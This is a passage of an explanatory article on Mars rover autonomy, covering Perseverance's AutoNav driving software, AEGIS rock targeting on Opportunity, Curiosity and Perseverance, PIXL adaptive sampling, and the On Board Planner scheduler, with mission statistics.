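The software also allows for slip by examining a larger patch of ground for each wheel on steeper slopes and farther along the path. A larger patch usually contains more bumps and dips, so the check becomes stricter as the rover's future position becomes less certain.

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) compared the methods in simulation, using 20 maps for each rock density. The older method succeeded in only 40% of runs where rocks covered 10% of the ground. The new method performed better on cluttered ground, mainly because it let the rover straddle rocks.

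Abcouwer and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which places would fail the clearance check. On simulated height maps held back from training, it was right about 95% of the time. That is far too unreliable for deciding where to drive a rover, so they kept the original check and used the predictions only to put the paths in a better order for checking. In simulation, AutoNav then needed far fewer checks and reached its goal at least as often. A wrong prediction could waste time or lead to a longer path, but it could not make AutoNav approve a dangerous one.

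### Computing while the wheels turn

Perseverance and Curiosity have the same top speed, 4.2 centimetres a second, so each needs at least 24 seconds to drive a metre. Perseverance is faster with AutoNav because it computes while it is moving. A second processor board, which includes a chip configured for image processing, measures distances and slip while the main computer chooses the next move. JPL calls this "thinking while driving", and McHenry and colleagues estimate that the rover would drive at less than half the speed without it.

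The overlap also makes planning harder, because the software has to plan from a place the rover has not reached yet. While the rover drives one metre, the software chooses the next, using a map whose latest images were taken at the start of the previous metre. If the rover slips, it will not start the next metre from the planned place. The software therefore rechecks the move just before the rover makes it, using a newer estimate of the rover's position.

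If the software has not found a safe move by the time the wheels stop, the rover waits. Engineers call this "overthinking". Simulations predicted it in about 20% of planning cycles on difficult ground, but rarely on easy ground.

AutoNav is now about as fast as a directed drive, and Verma and colleagues say this is why the operations team chooses it so often.

### What people still set

When rover planners have recent images, they usually direct up to the first 30 metres of a drive themselves and then hand over to AutoNav. They place waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart. They also draw zones that the rover must stay inside or keep out of, because AutoNav has information only about the shape of the terrain, and a sample tube or patch of deep sand might look harmless on a height map. The planners' limits on tilt, slip and driving time still apply after the handover.

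People also choose the route, which can matter more than any of these settings. In March 2022 the team wanted to reach an ancient river delta 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line. The direct route crossed Séítah, an area of rocky outcrops and sand ripples, where the planners expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols. They chose a 4.8-kilometre route around it, where they expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres a sol using AutoNav.

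They forecast 22 drives, and the rover took 24, finishing within 31 sols. AutoNav accounted for 94.8% of the 5,063 metres the rover drove. Both the software and the people who had found terrain suited to it contributed to this success.

Over the last three sols, the data from each drive arrived too late for the next planning shift, so planners extended the route each day without knowing where the rover had stopped. The rover recorded which stretch of the route it was on, so it could skip the parts it had finished when a longer version of the plan arrived. It covered 699.9 metres this way.

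### Dangers that a height map does not show

In spring 2009 Spirit got stuck near Home Plate, which the team on Earth had chosen to pass on the western side. The rover was driving backwards, dragging a front wheel that had failed in 2006, when its wheels broke through a thin crust into loose sand. Engineers spent months rehearsing an escape with test rovers in a sandbox at JPL, but in January 2010 NASA declared Spirit a stationary research platform. The rover could not tilt its solar panels far enough towards the low winter Sun, and it stopped transmitting in March.

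AutoNav would probably not have made a better choice. Stereo images show the shape of the surface, and a crust over loose powder can have the same shape as firm soil. The difference appears only when a wheel presses on the ground. Visual odometry can measure slip once it starts, but by then the wheel may have begun to sink.

Perseverance's planners had a similar surprise in autumn 2024 on Summerland Trail, part of the climb out of Jezero Crater. They had expected an easy drive up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees, because it looked like ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and drive after drive ended when the rover reached its limits. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and thought the ground there might be less slippery. They got the rover there by driving it across the slope, sometimes backwards, and it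 eventually reached the top. At Midtoya, another sandy slope, slip exceeded 94% and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to study.

In 2013, Curiosity's planners found that sharp rocks fixed in the ground were punching holes in the rover's thin aluminium wheels much faster than expected. A pointed rock a few centimetres high is low enough to drive over, so a height map alone does not show that it is dangerous. Planners learned to look for these rocks in images, had the rover photograph its wheels regularly, and steered towards softer ground where they could. Sand was often the safer surface for Curiosity, although it had trapped Spirit. Rankin and colleagues list the wheel damage among the reasons Curiosity has used AutoNav so little. JPL gave Perseverance redesigned wheels.

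Even when a rock shows up on the map, the map may not show how much of it is buried. In 2023, three of Perseverance's steering movements failed within four sols. Verma and colleagues concluded that in two of them the wheels had pushed against rocks that were mostly underground and held fast. In response, the team had the rover turn on the spot less often.

### When the limits were too strict

AutoNav can also reject ground that the rover could cross safely. In March 2024 Perseverance entered an area of slopes and dense rocks where the software repeatedly failed to find a path. People directed the drives for two months. The rover averaged 43 metres per drive over 35 drives, compared with 130 metres on its AutoNav drives.

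Part of the problem was a rule against planning any path with a tilt above 16 degrees. JPL had based the rule on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. It had caused little trouble in three years on mostly flat ground, so the team had not needed to find out how much of the caution was necessary.

Rover planners and analysts reviewed AutoNav's settings with some of its original developers. They raised the planning limit to 20 degrees and later, after running thousands of simulated drives, to 24. They kept a separate limit of 25 degrees, at which the rover stops regardless of its plan. They also found that AutoNav required 5 centimetres more room under the body than the rover needed, so they cut the requirement from 25 centimetres to 20. AutoNav would now accept the path over the rock in the example above.

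In the weeks after the last tilt change, in August 2024, AutoNav always found a path, but slip soon ended four out of five drives early. AutoNav had been using a single model of how much the rover slips at each angle. The team put several models on board, and planners began choosing among them after measuring the slip in a new area. A model that predicts more slip makes the clearance check stricter, so the team could raise the limit on measured slip from 60% to as much as 80%.

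Other improvements needed new software, which Perseverance began using in August 2025. Some of the software's features stayed switched off for months because the team would not use them on Mars until it had finished driving tests with the test rover on Earth. Those tests had to wait because engineers had removed motors from that rover to see how long the motors would last.

### Seeing why the rover chose a path

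After a drive, rover planners can use a program called Caspian to replay it from the rover's recorded data and see why AutoNav chose one path over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a Caspian replay of a December 2025 drive whose waypoints came from a generative AI model. Black lines extending from the rover show the candidate paths at each moment. Pale blue lines mark the wheel tracks, with the height map beneath them.

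JPL's *Computer Simulation of Perseverance's First Autonav Drive* (2021) uses colours to show why the rover rejected certain paths. On blue paths, a wheel might have dropped too far. Pink paths left too little room under the body, and yellow paths led onto unmapped ground. Safe paths were grey, except for the chosen one, which was white. If the rover makes a detour, a planner can use these colours to tell whether a rock was in the way or part of the map was missing.

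Such explanations are much easier to follow than the lists of conflicting constraints that MAPGEN could produce for a daily plan. AutoNav rejects a path for a physical reason at a particular place, and a picture can show both the reason and the place.

Caspian also helped explain why Perseverance stopped after only 14 metres on the third sol of a weekend plan in 2022. The planners had drawn keep-out zones around two craters, leaving a corridor between them. As a rover drives, the uncertainty about its position grows, and AutoNav enlarges the zones to allow for the error. After 470 metres over the three sols, the enlarged zones blocked the corridor. Caspian showed the blocked area on the map, as the planners had expected. They worked out the rover's position from new images, and it drove through.

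Details of AutoNav's choices during a drive often arrive after the next planning shift. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of images, and the team usually retrieves only about one image pair in five, plus the last few. The analyst who approves further driving therefore checks first that the rover is stable and that nothing dangerous is near it, and can usually leave questions about AutoNav's choices until later.

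### Fixing the rover's position from orbital maps

Errors in visual odometry add up to as much as 35 metres on long drives, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). People used to correct them by matching a panorama from the rover with orbital images, and sending the rover its position could take a day or more.

Perseverance first made this correction itself in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. It took five pairs of images of the ground all around it, and its software turned them into a view from above. The software then found where this view best matched an orbital map stored on the rover, which had a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. This position replaced the rover's earlier estimate and was less uncertain, so AutoNav no longer had to enlarge the keep-out zones as much. The rover did this successfully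 again on 16 February.

JPL reports that the matching takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. Before using it on Mars, engineers tried it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right location every time. The test covered only ground that Perseverance had already visited, and a new area could look quite different.

The need to find its position no longer limits how far the rover can drive without contacting Earth, and JPL says it can now cover "potentially unlimited distances". Its map and daylight still limit it. The map it used in February covered roughly a square kilometre. Mark Maimone, one of the leaders of Perseverance's robotics team, told NASA that the rover parks by mid-afternoon when driving towards the Sun because of glare in its cameras.

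### Distance by drive mode and the 2026 record

The papers by Verma and colleagues and by Maimone and colleagues show how much of Perseverance's driving AutoNav has done:

| Drive mode | Up to September 2024 | Up to December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoNav chooses the path and avoids hazards | 22,332 m (75.1%) | 31,857 m (75.3%) |
| The rover follows a path from Earth but stops if its map shows a hazard | 180 m (0.6%) | 257 m (0.6%) |
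| The rover follows a path from Earth without using its map to avoid hazards | 7,275 m (24.5%) | 9,911 m (23.4%) |

By September 2024, the last row included 4,554 metres on which the rover still mapped the ground and 2,405 metres on which it used visual odometry alone. The rover had used neither on only 316 metres, about 1% of the total. AutoNav chose the path for about 78% of the distance added between the two dates, even though the rover was climbing the crater rim for part of that time.

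Opportunity's 219-metre drive in March 2005 remained the longest in one sol for almost 17 years. Perseverance drove 319.8 metres in February 2022 and 347.7 metres in April 2023. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 of them. The team had timed the start for when the motors would be warm enough and worked out how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered its cameras' view. Onboard scheduling has also allowed earlier starts and longer drives.

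On 11 October 2026, its 2,006th sol, Perseverance drove 91 metres and brought its total to 45.22 kilometres, passing the 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity had covered in almost 15 years. The operations papers give higher totals for Perseverance because they count the distance the team commanded. By that count, it had passed 42.3 kilometres by December 2025. On the public odometer, it passed the marathon distance of 42.2 kilometres only on 14 June 2026, as IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* (2026) reports.

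Curiosity had driven only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Some of the difference from Perseverance comes from Curiosity's damaged wheels, its scientists' priorities, and the routes people chose for Perseverance with AutoNav in mind. But AutoNav has also done well on difficult ground. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

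## Choosing what to study: rocks picked by the rover, 2010 onwards

A long autonomous drive leaves a rover among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. Scientists cannot choose one to study until pictures arrive, and their choice reaches the rover only with the next uplink, usually a sol later. The rover often has daylight and power to spare in the meantime. Since 2010, three rovers have used the AEGIS software to pick targets during this wait. AEGIS uses criteria that scientists set in advance, so some researchers have asked whether it can find anything that scientists were not already looking for.

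### The hours after a drive

A panorama or a picture of the sky doesn't need careful aim, so a rover can take one anywhere. The wait matters more for Curiosity's ChemCam and Perseverance's SuperCam. Each fires a laser at a rock up to about 7 metres away, turns a spot only a millimetre or two across into glowing plasma, and identifies the elements from the light. The instrument needs a good estimate of the rock's distance in order to focus.

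People choose such targets in pictures taken since the rover last moved. When a plan includes a drive, the rover therefore has to measure all these targets before it sets off (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, 2024). Curiosity's team used to fill some of the time after a drive by firing ChemCam at a preset angle. Raymond Francis, who leads the work on AEGIS, recalled in NASA JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* that "half the time it would just hit soil."

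The gap could also get longer. Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues warn in *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers* that the relay orbiters are ageing and that rovers may have fewer chances to communicate.

### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS stands for Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, describe how the first version worked:

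1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, in a direction the team has chosen.
2. A program called Rockster finds sharp changes in brightness and joins these edges into closed outlines. Most of the outlines are rocks, but a shadow or a wheel track can produce one too.
3. AEGIS measures each outlined object's size, average brightness, shape and position in the picture.
4. It filters out objects that break a limit set by the team, such as very small ones.
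5. It ranks the rest by a profile that scientists have chosen, such as "large and dark".
6. It finds the centre of the top-ranked object, works out how far away it is and points the instrument there.
7. The instrument takes whatever measurement the team has specified.

On Opportunity, a profile could use one or two features. AEGIS calculated a score for each object:

score = (± first feature) + weight × (± second feature)

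A plus sign favours high values and a minus sign favours low ones. The weight, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second feature counts. The example below uses invented numbers, with size and brightness scaled from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.5. The team has also filtered out anything near the top of the picture, where the horizon is.

| Object | Size | Brightness | Score for "large and bright" | Score for "large and dark" |
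| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 | 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.40 = 1.10 | 0.7 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 |
| D, near the horizon | 1.0 | 0.9 | Filtered out | Filtered out |

AEGIS would pick B if the scientists asked for large, bright rocks and A if they asked for large, dark ones. Without the filter, D would have ranked first in the search for large, bright rocks, with a score of 1.45, and it might have been a distant hill.

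This calculation does not refer to geology, so scientists have to translate what they want into features visible in a greyscale image. Perseverance's default profile, for example, favours pale objects because bedrock in the area is usually paler than the loose soil around it.

### Sixteen runs on Opportunity

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, JPL engineers proposed AEGIS in 2007 together with the onboard scheduler that the mission turned down. AEGIS went ahead, and Opportunity received it in December 2009. The software had to share a 20 MHz processor, and its developers had to cut its memory use from 64 megabytes to less than 4. They tuned it on 246 pictures that Spirit and Opportunity had already taken of different kinds of ground.

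Estlin and colleagues list AEGIS's first 16 runs on Mars, in which it chose targets for close-up colour pictures. In ten of them, all or nearly all the objects it found were rocks. In two more, it correctly found nothing, because the picture showed mainly soil. One run reached its time limit. In the other three, the top choices were wheel tracks, cables on the rover's deck, and a speck near the horizon. None of these pictures contained significant rocks, and the team changed the settings afterwards to prevent similar mistakes.

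A bad choice on Opportunity cost little more than a wasted picture. Curiosity's version of AEGIS would control a laser.

### Curiosity and the comparison with blind aiming

Curiosity's team installed AEGIS in October 2015 and gave it control in stages. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes months of trials in which the software at first only processed pictures and selected targets. The team gradually let it act on its choices, until it could point ChemCam and fire the laser. Scientists began using it routinely in May 2016.

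On Curiosity, AEGIS can either choose a rock itself after a drive or correct the aim at a target that people have chosen. The correction matters because the camera mast can be off by about two milliradians, which moves the laser spot by a centimetre on a rock five metres away, and many of the mineral veins that interest scientists are less than 5 millimetres wide. AEGIS takes a close-up, finds the vein and adjusts the pointing, which takes about a minute and a half. Francis and Estlin report that it had improved the aim in every run up to March 2018.

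*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the first mode over 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain. AEGIS picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. Every observation produced usable chemical data.

The 24% is an estimate of what blind aiming would have hit, since the rover did not fire a second, blind shot at each stop. However, a modest error in the estimate would not explain so large a difference. The difference also persisted over about four years of use from May 2016, for which NASA JPL reports more than 86% against less than 20%.

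These figures measure whether AEGIS followed instructions, not whether it chose as well as a geologist would have. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out that a fair comparison would give the human the same pictures and the same few minutes to decide, without data that arrived later.

ChemCam's average rate rose about 22%, from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol, after AEGIS came into use. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity. Scientists also began planning around its results, which sometimes arrive in time for the next shift. If a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has already measured one, scientists can focus on the other two.

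### Half the targets on a long drive

Perseverance first used AEGIS with SuperCam in May 2022, with standard settings, and began using adjustable settings in February 2023. By May 2026, the rover had used AEGIS to select 293 targets.

The laser can leave small pits in titanium, so it could damage the rover. Sunlight entering SuperCam's telescope could also damage the instrument. AEGIS rejects any target that would point the instrument too close to the Sun or put part of the rover in the beam. It checks this using the actual positions of the arm and wheels, and the rover cancels the measurement if either has moved since. Separate flight software checks every command again, but it has never had to block an AEGIS command on Perseverance, according to NASA JPL.

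The failures that Francis and colleagues describe are less serious. Where rocks are few, small or dark, AEGIS sometimes picks a patch of pale soil between them. Once, the rover ended an autonomous drive on a slope, with its camera tilted up into the Sun. AEGIS found few objects in the glare and rejected them all, so SuperCam measured nothing. The team now points the camera away from the west after such drives.

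Over 83 sols in 2024, Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres to Bright Angel. Its team prepared 48 plans and used AEGIS in 45 of them. SuperCam's laser measured 112 targets, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose all the laser targets.

### Measuring longer where the chemistry looks unusual

AEGIS chooses targets by appearance alone, but PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the end of Perseverance's arm, can respond to a rock's chemistry while still measuring it. PIXL scans the rock overnight, stopping for 10 seconds at each point of a grid. A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres, has 2,337 points and takes about 10 hours.

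Longer stops give clearer readings, but PIXL does not have time to make them at every point, and nobody knows beforehand which points will land on a rare mineral grain. PIXL's software checks each reading before moving on. If the reading matches a rule, the instrument stays for another 30 seconds. Measuring for four times as long halves the relative noise, because relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the measuring time. The team usually allows 45 of these longer stops per scan, which add 22.5 minutes in total.

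*Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* explains how people make the rules. The science team names the minerals it cares about. Analysts then mark each point in earlier PIXL scans from Mars as above or below a threshold, such as 2.25% chromium oxide by weight. A learning program finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The team compared 27 candidate chromium thresholds in simulation and chose one that caught many of the right points with few false alarms.

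On Mars, the software reduces each reading to 22 numbers, most of them the strength of one element's signal. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. If the total is above zero, PIXL stops for longer. In a much simplified rule with invented numbers, the total might be 0.9 × chromium − 0.2 × aluminium − 0.1 × iron. Chromium, aluminium and iron signals of 4, 5 and 10 would give 3.6 − 1 − 1 = 1.6, so PIXL would stay. If the chromium signal were only 1, the total would be −1.1 and PIXL would move on.

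The team checked the rules on about 13,300 points from 12 scans made after it had trained them:

| Material | Threshold by weight | Points above the threshold that triggered a longer stop | Longer stops at points below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium oxide | 2.25% | 126 of 128 | 19 of 145 |
| Phosphorus oxide | 3.50% | 54 of 58 | 22 of 76 |
| Titanium oxide | 3.00% | 25 of 29 | 31 of 56 |
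| Carbonates | 4.58% | 68 of 556 | 85 of 153 |

The chromium rule worked very well. The carbonate rule missed most of its targets, partly because PIXL cannot detect carbon directly. Other rules covered manganese, which rarely appeared, and sudden jumps in copper and zirconium. Most of the copper alarms were false, caused by X-rays reflecting off crystals.

The longer stops seldom changed a mineral's main composition by more than the measurement error, but they were more useful for correcting mistakes. In one target, short readings suggested that some grains were rich in zinc and yttrium, but the longer ones detected neither. Spending the same 22.5 minutes on ordinary points would have enlarged the scan by only about 6%.

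A scan on sol 865 exposed a weakness in the fixed limit on longer stops. PIXL had used all 45 before it was halfway through, mostly on phosphorus and chromium, because the software used them in the order it met qualifying points and reserved none. It then passed three points rich in zirconium, which the team particularly wanted to study because zirconium minerals are rare and tiny. Simulation showed that the rule people had written for zirconium would have selected all three if any stops had been left.

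### Can a fixed profile find something new?

Scientists on a rover team normally decide what to study by argument and consensus. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, state that scientists, not engineers, determine which data are meaningful. AEGIS is consistent with this principle because scientists choose its profile. But they choose it before they have seen the rocks, and Perseverance's team often keeps the same profile for long periods. If the profile always specifies pale bedrock, the rover may pass unusual dark stones every week without measuring any of them.

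Francis, who leads the work on AEGIS, worked with Wagstaff and colleagues to address this limitation. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020), they tested software that ranks rocks by how much they differ from those the rover has already seen. One method, called an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the collection of rocks at random, by size or brightness for example, until each rock is alone. An unusual rock ends up alone after fewer splits.

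Francis went through old Curiosity pictures and marked 108 objects that scientists might have considered new, such as unusual textures and pale veins. The researchers then took 28 sols with at least one such object and let each method pick two objects per sol, using only earlier sols for comparison. The highest possible score was 54:

| Method | Novel objects picked |
| --- | --- |
| Isolation forest, using brightness and shape | 34 |
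| AEGIS, with the profile in use at the time | 23 |
| Random choice (average of ten trials) | 14.5 |

AEGIS missed many of the novel objects, so the worry has some basis. It still did better than chance, probably because scientists' usual preferences overlap with what one scientist considers new. All five novelty methods beat AEGIS when each used the image data that suited it best.

The test has weaknesses, though. One person decided what counted as novel, and every sol in the test had something novel. On a sol with nothing novel, a novelty detector would still pick a target. Some of the targets picked in the test were also poor. The methods sometimes chose a cluster that looked unusual because Rockster had wrongly outlined it as one rock. They also chose a distant slab partly covered in sand, where the laser would probably have missed the rock.

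The best method also varies. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection*, which used only raw brightness, AEGIS came third in early trials, ahead of the isolation forest and two other novelty methods. Colour could help, because meteorites and veins may stand out mainly in near-infrared light, according to *VAD4Space* (2026), a benchmark built from Curiosity pictures. That project uses novelty to flag pictures for people to review, which is less demanding than aiming a laser.

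Wagstaff and colleagues suggested using both approaches on each drive, with one target chosen to fit the scientists' profile and another chosen for novelty. The evidence for this comes from old images. The new features that NASA JPL lists for AEGIS in 2026 mostly give operators more settings to adjust.

Francis and Estlin say that AEGIS has helped studies of how much Martian rock varies from place to place, because it provides so many more measurements. But if AEGIS prefers pale bedrock, its targets are a biased sample of what is there. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about PIXL, whose longer readings at selected points do not test the points left out. Random targets did badly at finding novelty, but a few of them would let scientists estimate the bias.

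Some evidence also suggests that AEGIS can find unexpected chemistry even when its target profile is fixed. It selects targets by appearance, and the laser then measures their chemistry, which the profile does not specify. On sol 1612, a target it had chosen gave the highest chlorine reading ChemCam had ever made. Another, 50 sols later, was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron, and scientists followed up both. On Perseverance, a target from sol 910 provided the first sign in Jezero Crater of silica-rich material formed in an ancient hot-water system. AEGIS can therefore lead to discoveries, but these examples do not reveal how many it missed.

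The best-supported reply to the worry about bias is that AEGIS mostly uses time when people could not have chosen a target. *Space AI* (2025) calls this a bounded extension of the science plan. The rise in ChemCam's output and the comparison with blind aiming both support this reply, because the realistic alternative after most drives was a blind shot or none, and even a biased choice of rock is better than either.

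This reply gets weaker as the mission relies more on AEGIS. On the way to Bright Angel, driving took up so much of the plans that it sometimes left no room for targets that people would have chosen beforehand. AEGIS made up for the loss, but half of the record of that route reflects the software's target profile. AEGIS measurements also use energy and time that could go to other work, including the optional activities that Perseverance's scheduler can now add.

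People still choose every core that Perseverance drills for possible return to Earth. They therefore keep control of the decisions that matter most, since each core uses one of a limited number of sample tubes, while a laser shot leaves most of a rock untouched. NASA JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* describes PIXL's data as helping scientists decide when to drill. But people may base these decisions on data from targets that software selected. At one stop, SuperCam readings from targets chosen by AEGIS showed that the rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the team drove on without taking a sample. Leaving saved several sols if those targets were typical of the site, but the team may have missed a good sample if they were not.

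Researchers working with legged robots on Earth are trying to let robots and scientists share the judgement about what to study. In *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (2026), a robot suggests where to sample next, gives a reason, and learns from cases where the scientists decide otherwise. Its model of their priorities can change during the work, because scientists tend to explore widely at first and later return to verify what they have found. A robot like this could adapt its criteria far more quickly than a team that updates a profile every few months. However, it needs a scientist available to disagree with its suggestions, which a rover on Mars does not have just after a drive.

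## Scheduling the rover's day: the problem and the software, 2012 to 2023

AutoNav and AEGIS make use of time that a rover would otherwise spend waiting for people. Curiosity also lost time because of how its activities were scheduled. People on Earth set the start time of nearly every activity without knowing exactly how long the previous one would take or how warm the rover would be. They allowed extra time in case things went badly, so on an ordinary sol the rover was awake but idle for part of the day. For Perseverance, JPL built the On Board Planner, a scheduler that runs on the rover and sets the times of activities there. It took over in October 2023. JPL kept it simple because it has to run on a slow computer and people have to be able to predict roughly what it will do.

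### Where Curiosity's sols went

Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, examined 67 sols of Curiosity's mission, beginning in autumn 2014. The sols covered a survey of an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, a long drive through a valley called Artist's Drive, and a study of Marias Pass, where two rock formations meet. For each sol, the researchers compared the planned times and energy use with the rover's records, and read the team's daily reports to find out what each activity was for. They also interviewed five scientists, three rover planners and five engineers who led the planning shifts.

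They then sorted the sols by how much each had contributed to the project's goal:

| What happened on the sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct progress towards the goal | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Progress, but in a plan for several sols that limited the team's options | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A drive the team had not expected to need | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Little progress, because the rover had moved and nobody had seen the new site | 5 | 4 | 3 |
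| Work put off because of a conflict or a failed activity | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Very little activity, because the team had no time to prepare more | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 24 |

The rover made good progress on 35 of the 67 sols. The largest losses occurred because people had to see new data before they could choose targets or plan a drive. At Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts fell in a period when the downlink arrived too late to use that day. Scheduling software can do little about this because it can only arrange work that somebody has already specified.

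The researchers also found a lot of unused capacity, which a scheduler might recover. Curiosity's generator sometimes produced energy that the full batteries could not store, and its computer was often on while the rover did little or nothing. As a rule of thumb, the researchers assumed that 200 watt-hours of wasted energy, or two hours of idle computer time, could have supported one more hour of driving or observing. By this rule, the rover could have done another 72 hours of work at Pahrump Hills, 62 at Artist's Drive and 70 at Marias Pass, a total of 204 hours, or about three hours a sol. They checked that Pahrump Hills had enough unused daylight for the extra work.

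Three hours a sol is probably more than a scheduler alone could have recovered. Energy did not limit the team at Pahrump Hills or Marias Pass, and people often ran out of time to prepare and check commands before the rover ran out of capacity. The study also left out drilling campaigns, so it may not represent the sols when energy was tightest.

On other sols, the energy forecast did lead the team to give up science. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) quotes a report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the team dropped work on a discarded rock sample and cut back weather measurements to keep the predicted battery charge above its limits. The engineers interviewed in 2016 who led planning shifts agreed that their energy forecasts harmed productivity more than any of their other forecasts. The battery usually held more charge than they had predicted. Two interviewees suggested letting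 the rover manage its own time and energy, since it would have a record of how long each activity had actually taken.

### How caution leaves a rover awake and idle

Curiosity's team used fixed-time sequencing, which JPL calls master/submaster. A master sequence runs the whole sol. It wakes the rover, starts each block of work at a set time and shuts the computer down. A submaster sequence runs the activities within a block, such as the pictures and laser measurements before a drive.

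Each block ends with margin, which is time reserved in case an activity takes longer than expected. A cleanup period follows, in which the master sequence stops anything still running and returns the instruments to a known state. If the work finishes early, the master sequence still waits for the cleanup time before moving on. Gaines and colleagues found that activities rarely needed their margin and needed the cleanup even less often, so most of this time was wasted.

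The team needed some margin because small delays are hard to predict. For example, a camera may take longer than usual to focus or set its exposure, and the time to compress a picture varies.

Heating is harder to predict. Motors and some instruments must reach a safe temperature before the rover can use them, and how long this takes depends on the weather and the time of day. Preparing heating tables took so much work that the team had only a few, such as one for winter and one for summer. Each was based on the coldest conditions in its period, so the rover was usually warmer than the plans assumed. At Pahrump Hills, the plans allowed a total of 11 hours for heating, but the rover needed about 4.

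These overestimates also affected the energy forecast, because a longer activity uses more energy. Engineers also made the energy estimates for individual activities conservative, and they could not easily correct them afterwards because the rover reports only its total power use. If it heats a motor, takes a picture and runs its computer at the same time, engineers cannot tell how much of the power the camera used.

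These precautions were meant to prevent damage, which could occur if the battery fell below 40% or a motor ran too cold. But an awake rover uses more power than its generator supplies, so a very cautious plan can waste battery energy by keeping the rover awake while it waits.

Parjan and Gaines (2024) write that every Mars rover mission so far has had difficulty predicting how much time and energy activities will take. Better forecasts would reduce the waste, but nobody on Earth can know in advance how much a wheel will slip or exactly how cold a morning will be. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, identify limited communication as the other half of the problem. People on Earth usually have to wait until the next sol to move an activity forward, so the rover has to do it itself.

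### Two missions that went without a scheduler

NASA had already flown software of this kind. In 1999, the Remote Agent experiment planned and ran activities on the Deep Space One probe for 48 hours. A scheduler called CASPER was used on the Earth Observing One satellite for more than 12 years, starting in 2003.

Opportunity's mission turned down the CASPER scheduler in 2007, when it approved AEGIS. JPL considered an onboard scheduler again during Curiosity's early design and left it out, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) in *Mission Systems Engineering*.

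A likely reason for the different treatment is that scheduling mistakes could do more harm. On Opportunity, a poor choice by AEGIS wasted a picture, but a poor schedule could leave the battery too low for the next sol or have the rover doing something else when an orbiter passed overhead. Opportunity's managers also already had MAPGEN.

Success on a satellite was only modest evidence that a scheduler would work on a rover. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, point out that conditions vary less in orbit than on Mars, and that a rover's activities are harder to predict than an orbiter's. This unpredictability makes a scheduler more useful on a rover but also harder to test.

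The argument changed with Perseverance, which had to collect rock samples and get more done per sol than Curiosity. JPL began developing the scheduler in 2016. Moffi and colleagues report that it was forecast at the time to shorten the main mission's work by about 70 sols, or about 7% of the planned one and a half Martian years (about 1,000 sols).

### What people decide and what the rover decides

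The On Board Planner is one part of what JPL calls Simple Planner. The other part consists of the tools and procedures that people use with it on Earth. Instead of a timetable, the team sends the rover a plan file, which lists the activities and the conditions for each one:

- how long it should take and how much energy it should use
- the earliest and latest times at which it may start
- its priority
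- what must happen first, such as a drive that has to finish successfully before the rover photographs the new site
- whether it is mandatory or optional.

People also set limits for the plan as a whole. They give the lowest battery charge the rover may reach and the charge it should still have when the next plan takes over. The On Board Planner then works out the rest:

| Decision | Fixed-time sequencing | Simple Planner |
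| --- | --- | --- |
| Which activities are worth doing | People | People |
| The commands within each activity | People | People |
| When to communicate with orbiters and Earth | People | People |
| When each activity starts | People | The rover, within the permitted times |
| When to heat, wake and sleep | People | The rover |
| What to do with spare time and energy | Usually nothing | The rover adds optional activities that fit |

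An optional activity is one the rover may add if time and energy allow. The original design also had the rover check whether it had room for the data, but JPL dropped this check because it would have saved too little. People can similarly make a drive flexible by letting it continue until the battery charge reaches a limit.

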